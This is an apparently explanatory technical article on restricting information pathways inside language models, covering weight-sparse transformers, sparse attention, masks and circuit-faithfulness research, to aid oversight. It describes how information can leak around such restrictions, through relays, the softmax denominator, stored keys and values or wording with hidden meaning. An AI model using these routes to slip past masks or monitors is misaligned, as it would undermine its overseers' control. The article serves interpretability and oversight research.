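# Restricting information pathways inside AI models to make them easier to oversee

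## How information moves inside a language model and where it can be blocked

To make AI models easier to oversee, developers can restrict their information pathways, building or training a model so that some parts cannot pass information to others, or can pass it only through a narrow channel. This is mostly done with large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one small piece at a time. In an ordinary language model, nearly every part can affect nearly every later part, which makes it hard for a person or a monitoring program to tell what led to a given answer.

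Researchers usually try to understand a language model after training, by analysing the finished network with outside tools. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out that many of these tools only approximate the network, so their explanations can differ from what it actually computes. They survey methods that instead build transparency into the network from the start. Most pathway restrictions are methods of this kind, although a few are meant only to keep two things separate, not to make the network transparent.

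### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "The parcel arrived on", for example, the last token is "on". The model looks this token up in a table called the embedding and gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large models. This vector, together with information about the token's position, starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself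 and all the layers communicate through it.

Each layer then does two things to the stream. Attention comes first, and in a standard transformer it is the only step that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At "on", each head computes a vector called a query. Every position it may read from supplies two more vectors, a key and a value. The head compares its query with each key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

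weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

Here t is the position that reads, s is a position it reads from, d is the length of the key vector, and softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the stream at "on". If "arrived" gets a large weight, information about arriving is then also present at "on".

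An attention link is a single permission for one position to read from another. An attention mask is any rule that sets the weights of chosen links to exactly zero, which software usually does by replacing their scores with minus infinity before the softmax. Language models already have one such mask, the causal mask, which lets a head read only from its own position and earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). That still leaves 500,500 links per head for a text of 1,000 tokens.

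The feed-forward block comes next and processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, often four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back. Many recent models use a mixture of experts here, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert also processes tokens separately, so the design adds no new route between positions. It does produce a record of which experts handled which token, but an expert may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

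The attention and feed-forward blocks both add their output to the stream without overwriting anything. Ignoring some rescaling, the stream after any layer equals the original embedding plus the sum of all attention and feed-forward outputs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Layer 2's output is still in the stream at layer 40 unless another component cancels it. By default, then, any component's output can influence any later component (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

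*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts about 630 million possible connections between writing and reading components in GPT-2 small, and about 130 billion in a model with 6.9 billion weights. These are channels that the weights permit, whether or not a particular text uses them. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has 100 times as many neurons writing to it as it has dimensions, so the signals overlap and are hard to read directly.

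Researchers search for circuits, small sets of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A common check is ablation, which means removing or freezing a component to see what the model can no longer do. Wang removed one group of attention heads and eliminated 94.7% of a model's in-context copying, its ability to repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is good evidence that the copying needed those heads, but weaker evidence that they do all of it. An ablation that has no effect is even weaker evidence that the component did nothing, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

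After the last layer, the model turns the stream at "on" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token, say "Monday", and the text with that token added becomes the model's next input. A model produces its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning and before it answers or acts, in the same way. The sampled token is a very narrow channel, since one choice from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens carries less than 16 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits.

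More than the text carries over from one step to the next, however. To avoid repeating work, software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, and heads at "Monday" read from that store. It holds results of internal computation that were never put into words. A head in layer 20 can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions, so information on this route moves forward through the text and up through the layers, never back down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build on this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. In a standard transformer, they point out, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through written tokens. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step.

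Some current models may not work this way. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a term for looped models, which are transformers that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping lets results from late layers reach early layers without first being written out as text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would allow some looping, but not a great deal.

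### Running the model and training it

Everything described so far happens in the forward pass, the run from input to prediction, during which the weights stay fixed. Training adds a backward pass. The training software compares the prediction with the token that came next, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

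There are two kinds of influence to block. In the forward pass, one piece of text affects what the model computes about another. In the training update, a piece of data affects the weights, and through them everything the model does later. Blocking one kind of influence does not necessarily block the other. If a mask hides one passage from another during training, no gradient (the error signal that training sends backwards) flows through the masked links, but the hidden passage can still change the weights, which are shared across all positions. Sampling also interrupts the gradient, because picking a token is a discrete choice. Sheffield and colleagues note that in current models no gradient passes through a sampled token into the step that produced it. They treat this as one reason why tokens keep roughly their ordinary meanings, since training cannot fine-tune them as a private code the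 way it tunes internal vectors.

### What each restriction closes

The restrictions differ in which of these routes they close, and each leaves others open.

| What it closes | How | Where information can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between neurons | Training holds most weights at zero | Through the connections that remain |
| Links between positions | Each position reads from only a few others | Along a chain of permitted links |
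| Reading from certain sources | A mask depends on where the text came from, such as a web page | Through other positions that have read the source |
| A layer's bandwidth | The layer passes on only named concepts, or the stream splits into separate channels | Through a side channel, or inside the concept scores |
| The route from one reasoning step to the next | Only written text leads back to the early layers | Through stored keys and values, or in wording with a hidden meaning |
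| Which data may change which weights | Gradient routing lets chosen training data update only chosen parts | Through weights that several kinds of data share |

The right-hand column lists forms of leakage, in which information travels by a route that a restriction was meant to close or is hidden inside a channel meant for something else. The simplest case takes only two layers. Suppose a mask stops the position where a model makes a decision from reading a suspicious web page, but allows a summary in between to read the page and the decision position to read the summary. In layer 1, the summary's stream picks up information from the page, and in layer 2, the decision position reads it from the summary. The information arrives even though the direct link stays at zero in both layers, so a mask has to close every indirect path as well.

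Designers sometimes leave a path around a restriction on purpose. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces the prediction to pass through a set of named, human-readable concepts, and it tends to discard useful information that those concepts do not cover. Some versions therefore add a second, unlabelled channel around the layer. Gao and colleagues count these versions among the transparent designs but concede that they gain capability by giving up part of the match between explanation and computation. That seems fair, and it means that an overseer can learn little from the label "bottleneck" alone about how much information bypasses the layer.

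### Three different aims

Discussions of these methods often run together three aims that call for different evidence.

One aim is readable computation, meaning that a person or a monitor can tell what the model is computing from its internals or its written reasoning. This is judged by faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation, circuit or chain of thought reflects what the model computed. Removing most connections between neurons serves this aim. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) pursues the same aim by splitting the residual stream to keep information from the tokens themselves separate from information from context.

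A guarantee of non-influence, or non-interference, means that changing one input cannot change a given output or internal state. If no path leads from a web page to the part of a system that approves payments, then no wording of the page can alter the approval, including wordings that nobody has thought to test. Testing cannot provide this assurance because, as Barez and colleagues remark, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. The guarantee also does not require anyone to understand what happens on either side of the barrier.

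The remaining aim is to keep a capability in a known part of the model, so that a developer can remove it or restrict access to it. Dangerous biological knowledge is the obvious candidate. The natural test is to ablate the module that holds the capability. The test succeeds only if the capability disappears and the rest of the model still works.

Success at one of these goals is poor evidence of success at another. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism, and even confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour, does not guarantee reliable control of that behaviour. A readable circuit may still take in untrusted text, and a module that a developer can delete cleanly may be impossible to read.

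### What a restriction costs

A restriction usually makes the model less capable, and researchers measure the decline as higher prediction loss, lower benchmark scores, or the extra compute needed to make up the difference.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Raising the loss by 1% lowers that probability only to about 13.3%, but making up the difference takes a good deal of compute.

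Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05, with no lower limit above zero. Suppose a restricted model has 1% higher loss at every level of compute. To match the unrestricted model's loss, it needs 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22 times as much compute, or about 22% more. The ratio of the compute that two methods need to reach the same loss is called a compute multiplier.

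The 22% is an illustration that depends on the assumed curve. Text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, so later researchers often add a floor, called the irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published curves. Fits without a floor mostly give an exponent near 0.05. The 2022 study known as Chinchilla set the floor at 1.69 and found an exponent of 0.154 for the loss above it. On the Chinchilla curve, making up for a 1% increase in loss takes proportionally more compute the better the model is. It takes about 22% more at a loss of 2.5, the same as before, but about 50% more at a loss of 2.0, because 1% of the loss is then a larger share of what remains above the floor.

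The exponents are uncertain. Ferbach and colleagues got values from 0.048 to 0.074 for the same training runs by changing only the upper limit they set on the floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such curves as local empirical models that are good over the measured range. Converting loss to compute is useful for judging whether the extra compute is nearer 20% or 200%, but not for much finer estimates.

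Benchmark scores have no comparable formula. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which the model can predict from nearby words. Restricting long-range attention links could leave that average almost unchanged while sharply lowering the model's score on a test that depends on one detail from fifty pages earlier.

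## Removing most of the connections between neurons

Each neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others, so fully explaining one means accounting for thousands of inputs and outputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI describe training models whose neurons have only a few dozen connections each. OpenAI's plain-language companion piece, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), lists better oversight as one motive. Reading a model's chain of thought is useful today, but OpenAI warns that it may stop working. An explanation of the computation itself would rest on fewer assumptions.

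### Training with almost every weight at zero

The models follow the GPT-2 design, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, or channels. They were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. At each training step, the optimiser (the software that turns gradients into weight changes) first adjusts every weight. The training software then keeps a fixed share of the entries in each weight matrix, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. Because the optimiser still adjusts the zeroed weights at later steps, a removed connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another.

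The models start dense because a gradual transition helps training, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit covers the embeddings as well as the attention and feed-forward blocks. The main exception is a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, which is added directly to the output. The table is easy to interpret and leaves the few nonzero weights available for other things. The researchers also let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero in most parts of the network, which helped a little more.

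A weight of exactly zero means there is no direct connection between two nodes, and anyone who has the weights can check this. But sparsity on this scale does not provide non-interference, because nodes can still influence many others indirectly. If each node feeds 30 others, one node can influence up to 900 nodes in two steps and 27,000 in three.

### Why a concept stays in one place

Ordinary models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A dense model already has all the connections this requires, but under a tight limit, superposition uses up many of the connections allowed. Suppose 20 later neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string. Reading that fact takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 weights if it is stored as a pattern across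 50 channels, but only 20 if it is stored in one channel. Training with a fixed limit on the number of weights therefore favours the single channel.

Superposition also produces interference weights. These are useless or harmful connections between meaningful components, and they exist only because so many signals share one narrow residual stream. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer model completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A person reading the weights would notice this connection first, even though it can only make predictions worse.

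The researchers rewrote this model, which has 2.9 million weights, as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. A connection's size was a poor predictor of whether it helped. The helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's weights, so removing interference would leave a great deal to read, at least with the features the researchers used. Weight-sparse training instead tries to prevent interference, since a useless connection takes a place that a useful one could fill.

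### Cutting a model down to one task

The OpenAI team wrote 20 small tasks to test whether the sparse models are simpler inside. In each task, a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

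For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They treated the model as a graph in which each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node has an on/off switch, with the same setting for all prompts and positions. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. They learned the switch settings by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A hard switch gives no usable gradient, so the backward pass treats it as a smooth curve. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

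The 16-fold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier counts edges and compares models with equal pretraining loss. It held across a range of target losses. The researchers also ran the opposite test, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

The researchers' use of mean ablation made the test harder to pass. A common alternative, swapping activations between two paired prompts, misses anything the prompts share. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, which mean ablation detects. However, the researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text instead of a constant average.

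### Two circuits in detail

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first feed-forward block reads the embedding of the opening quotation mark and produces two signals at that position. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it shows that a string opens there. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the final token is a constant positive number, so the head gives most of its weight to the opening mark. It copies the type of that mark to the final position, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

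The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The diagram is therefore a complete account of how the model closes strings, but not of everything those components do. Working out a circuit at this level took a researcher about a day.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or, if it is a list within a list, with "]]". The embedding of an open bracket activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to all positions so far, so it averages the detector signal over the text and writes the result to one channel as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses that value as its query. When the value exceeds a threshold, the head becomes active and makes "]]" more likely.

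The model counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, which is unreliable because the result depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers therefore expected the average for a long nested list to fall below the threshold, so that the model would close the list with one bracket instead of two. The full, unpruned model made this error. They could also make it use two brackets instead of one by including an earlier code comment with unmatched open brackets. Dense models of similar capability had the same weakness on long lists.

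The correct prediction about the intact model is the most convincing result in the paper, because it does not depend on whether the pruning was sound. To get it, though, the researchers removed duplicate components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and another 59 components they left out have 1,217 more. They doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without data from the task. An overseer looking for behaviour nobody has yet identified would have no such data.

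### What it costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is roughly equivalent to a 26% to 41% higher loss at equal compute, based on Kaplan and colleagues' curve for dense models trained on ordinary text.

A model with so few nonzero weights takes more computing time to run, partly because it has to be much wider to reach the same loss and partly because graphics processors handle scattered weights inefficiently. These processors get most of their speed from units called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units. When the nonzero weights are scattered across a matrix, software must either send the Tensor Cores blocks that are almost entirely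 zeros or pick out the individual weights and use the slower units. The OpenAI team found the slower units worthwhile only when fewer than one weight in 100 was nonzero.

Purpose-built chips would narrow the efficiency gap between sparse and dense models but not close it, because wiring that can carry any weight to any multiplier takes up space that a dense design uses for arithmetic. Much of the work in training stays dense, because the software has to compute updates for the zeroed weights to decide which weights should survive. Many neurons also stop responding to anything during training, which wastes more computation. The team sees considerable room for improvement here, but does not expect models with scattered zeros ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

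Making the model larger improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, keeping fewer of them nonzero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. This moves the model along what the team calls the capability-interpretability frontier, the set of best available combinations of the two. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed and the model gets wider, both capability and interpretability improve. The wider model has more choice about where to place its connections, and fewer of them per neuron. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

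So far, the improvement with width has not extended to models large enough to be useful. The team had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable above some tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge, along with the compute required. For comparison, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. In a forum post about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team said it was unlikely that anyone would ever pretrain a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3 and learn from it what to look for in stronger ones. That plan depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways, and on complex behaviour having a compact description, which the team admits it may not have.

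Restricting how many neurons are active at once takes much less compute than restricting their connections. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block to be active at any position. An automated test scored its neurons at 0.866 for interpretability, where 0.5 is chance. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605, but needed only an eighth as many neurons. The paper estimates that a block must be about 2.3 times as wide to compensate for cutting its active neurons from 64 to 8. Each active neuron can still read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, so the circuits in this model are short lists of neurons with dense connections between them.

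### Whether the small circuits are faithful

In February 2026 a researcher outside OpenAI published a replication, using models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, about question marks, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher found several reasons to doubt that they reflected what the models were doing.

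In one test, the researcher changed the answers to the first pronoun task so that they made no sense. A normal prompt has the form "when Rita left," and the model should continue with "she". In the changed version, the right continuation was "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's, a pattern no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The genuine task took about 10 nodes, so the results for a real and an invented behaviour do differ somewhat. But if a search can find a small circuit for a behaviour the model does not have, finding one is weak evidence that the model works that way.

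Other circuits did a real task, but not in the way the full model does it. In the full model, the head that handles pronouns attends strongly to the name. One pruned circuit contained no queries or keys, so the head spread its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

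The most worrying finding is that a pruned circuit can behave differently from the full model on inputs that the pruning did not use. In the second pronoun task, a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", referring to Leo. The pruning data contained only pairs of one man and one woman. A circuit can get all of those right by using the gender of the first name, or by using the opposite of the gender of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it must mostly have used the first method. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender pairs.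 An overseer relying on one of them would have wrongly predicted the full model's behaviour on those pairs.

Part of the explanation is a rescaling step. Before each block and before the output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the stream's usual input, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes that contribute slightly to the right answer can dominate it. When the researcher froze the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Results on same-gender pairs improved in one model but worsened in a smaller one, so the amplification is not the whole problem. More generally, a search over thousands of switches can find combinations of removals whose side effects happen to cancel out. Ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, would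 make such accidents harder to exploit.

The replication's author concluded that the findings show a flaw in the pruning method but are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. Unlike the original, the replication replaced switched-off nodes with zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The author later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold advantage holds under a stricter pruning method.

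The OpenAI team's main measure is a count of a circuit's edges, which can fall without the decision becoming any simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and compared circuits while limiting the amplification just described. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. They contained slightly more nodes. The February replication counted nodes and still found an advantage on two of its three tasks, which suggests that training under the constraint has an effect that deleting weights afterwards does not.

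### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a different test, without pruning, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They took single nonzero weights from feed-forward blocks and checked whether they could briefly describe when each one matters across the whole range of training text, rather than just for one task.

They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules in the form of short Python functions. For one weight in the OpenAI model, for example, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". To score a rule f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

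recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_∅ − L_0)

Here L_0 is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds. They also restored the weight only where the rule does not hold, and called the resulting recovery the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. If a rule recovers 90% of the damage and its opposite recovers 10%, the score is 0.9. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and, to exclude rules that are nearly always true, apply to no more than half of all positions.

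| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the February replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the February replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test became stricter. Much of the dense models' apparent success depended on which text the researchers happened to sample. Their headline figures for sparse models, 12% to 31%, are higher than those in the strict column. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense models. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four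 models never changed, which makes the order the more dependable finding.

One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers. Some of its nine input weights handle one-digit numbers, and others handle two- or three-digit numbers. No rule based only on the current token could describe one weight in the string-closing circuit, because a quotation mark can either open or close a string. When rules could look back up to eight tokens, the score for that weight rose from −0.98 to 0.83. Other weights may have failed for similar reasons, because Python functions of nearby tokens cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound.

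They also write that most parameters in these models have an explanation, but that count includes parameters set to zero, which need none. By the strict measure, 85% or more of the connections that have any effect remain unexplained. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes then.

### Getting sparse circuits out of dense models

Developers are unlikely to deploy weight-sparse models at the frontier, so the method would be more useful for oversight if it could explain existing models. The OpenAI team made a first attempt at this with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of translators before every attention and feed-forward block. One translator turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises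 any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest.

In one trial, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to indicate a single one, then translated that change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second trial, on whether a colon or a new line comes next, worked less well. The experiments show that a feature found in the sparse model can be used to steer the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answers by the same steps. The team suggests, but has not yet reported, training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, where a partial explanation might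 support a safety argument at tolerable cost.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, without using a second model. This creates a new row of units between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, and researchers can switch the units off one by one, as with the nodes of a sparse model. The team fits A and B to reproduce W's output on a small sample of real activations, so that the limited number of weights is used for inputs that actually occur.

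The researchers first replaced one matrix at a time, in models of up to 27 billion weights. The resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from rival methods, which had used more than 100 times as much data. Exact factorisations into dense matrices did worse, which indicates that the improvement came from sparsity rather than from splitting the matrix in two. The researchers then replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90, but brief further training of the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with about 21 million for the decomposed model. The two models had circuits of similar quality on two of four tasks, and the decomposed model did better on the other two.

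This method requires much less training, though the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is. Only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the sparse model trained from scratch lacked the limit on activations that OpenAI had used. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the decomposed model, not the original. Further training made the decomposed GPT-2 slightly different from the original, so its circuits explain the original only to the extent that the two models behave alike. In the 27-billion-weight model, they replaced only one matrix, so it is unclear whether the errors would stay manageable if they replaced hundreds.

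*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses additional training to concentrate one of a model's behaviours into a smaller circuit. An automatic check reverses any cut that harms the behaviour or the model's general ability to predict text. The circuits become small enough to test every combination of their parts, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, so a developer would have to deploy that version to benefit.

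These approaches would be easier to trust if we knew that sparse and dense models use the same circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared dense models with models that had 25% to 90% of their weights at zero. The models had about 416 million weights and were trained to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The most important groups of connections in the dense model and the 75% sparse one had an overlap of 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for random selection. The overlap in the most important attention heads was 0.028 with random tie-breaking. It had first come out as 0.666 because many heads had tied scores and the software broke the ties by their order in the list.

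Low overlap between two trained models does not prove that they work differently, because different heads can carry out the same method in each. Sheng and Fu saw different components carry out the same broad sequence of steps in individual examples. A sparse model may therefore suggest what kind of mechanism to look for in a dense model but give little help in locating it.

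## Reducing attention links and separating internal channels

Even in a weight-sparse model, an attention head reads at least a little from every earlier position, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. Anyone tracing an answer back to its source therefore has to consider every token in the text. Researchers have tried two ways to restrict this flow of information. One removes most of the attention links from a trained model. The other builds a model in which attention and feed-forward blocks write to separate streams, and the heads exchange little or no information.

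### Closing links in a finished model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take an existing model and train it further with a gate on every attention link. When position t reads from position s, the gate is a weighted coin flip that uses the query and key the head already has:

A(t, s) = 1 with probability σ(q_t · k_s), and 0 otherwise

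The function σ turns any score into the probability that the gate opens, which is 99.3% for a score of 5 and 0.7% for a score of −5. The head computes its softmax weights as usual, multiplies each one by its gate, and adds up the values that get through. A closed gate removes a link completely, whereas a simple penalty on the softmax weights would leave many of them tiny but above zero, and tiny weights still carry information.

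Training then closes as many gates as it can without letting the prediction loss L rise past a chosen target τ:

minimise Σ σ(q_t · k_s) subject to L ≤ τ

The sum runs over every pair of positions, every head and every layer, and gives the expected number of open links. The software minimises Σ σ(q_t · k_s) + λ(L − τ) and adjusts λ as training proceeds. While the loss L is above the target τ, λ rises, which gives accuracy more weight. Once the loss drops below the target, λ falls and training goes back to closing links. This adjustment means the researchers do not have to guess the right penalty in advance. When the loss jumped about 100,000 steps into one run, the pressure to close links eased automatically until the model had recovered.

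Some of the same researchers had developed the method for a different problem. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer to predict how objects in a scene will move. Two billiard balls affect each other only when they are about to collide, so the correct links change from moment to moment. In simulated games, the researchers knew what had caused each movement and could check the model's links for errors. In a version of Pong, the links contained 1.5 errors on average, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary transformer, even though the researchers chose the most favourable cut-off for deciding which of the ordinary transformer's attention weights counted as links. Both models predicted about equally well. This is good evidence that the penalty can find real dependencies and doesn't just reduce the number of links, but nobody has a comparable record of the correct links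 for a language model.

Information can still get around a closed link by passing through a third token. Lei and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising whole routes. They multiplied together the link matrices of all the layers, each with an identity matrix added to represent a token's own residual stream:

routes = (A_L + I) … (A_2 + I)(A_1 + I)

Each entry of the result is the number of routes from one token to another. Draye and colleagues penalise only the individual links, so their training makes each layer sparse but does not specifically discourage relays.

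The softmax also lets some influence past a closed gate. An ordinary mask removes a position before the softmax, but this gate acts afterwards, so a closed position still counts in the total that the softmax divides by. A high score at that position shrinks the weights on every open link. Changing the position can therefore change the output, even though none of its content gets through. This kind of sparse attention cannot provide non-interference, even within a single layer.

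### How many links remain

The team sparsified GPT-2 small on texts of 64 tokens and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on texts of 512 tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44%. In a preliminary test on longer texts, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 kept about 0.4%.

A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 causal links per head, so 0.22% is about five links. The same calculation gives very different results for the three models.

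| Model | Tokens in the text | Links kept | Open links per head | Open links per head and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.22% | about 5 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | about 580 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | about 134,000 | 16 |

The paper does not specify whether its percentages refer to causal links or to all pairs of positions, including later ones that a head can never read. If they refer to all pairs, the counts roughly double. Either way, most positions in most GPT-2 heads read nothing. GPT-2's 144 heads together have around 660 open links on a 64-token text, which a patient person could look through. OLMo's 1,024 heads have around 590,000 on a 512-token text. A constant percentage hides this growth because the number of possible links rises with the square of the text's length.

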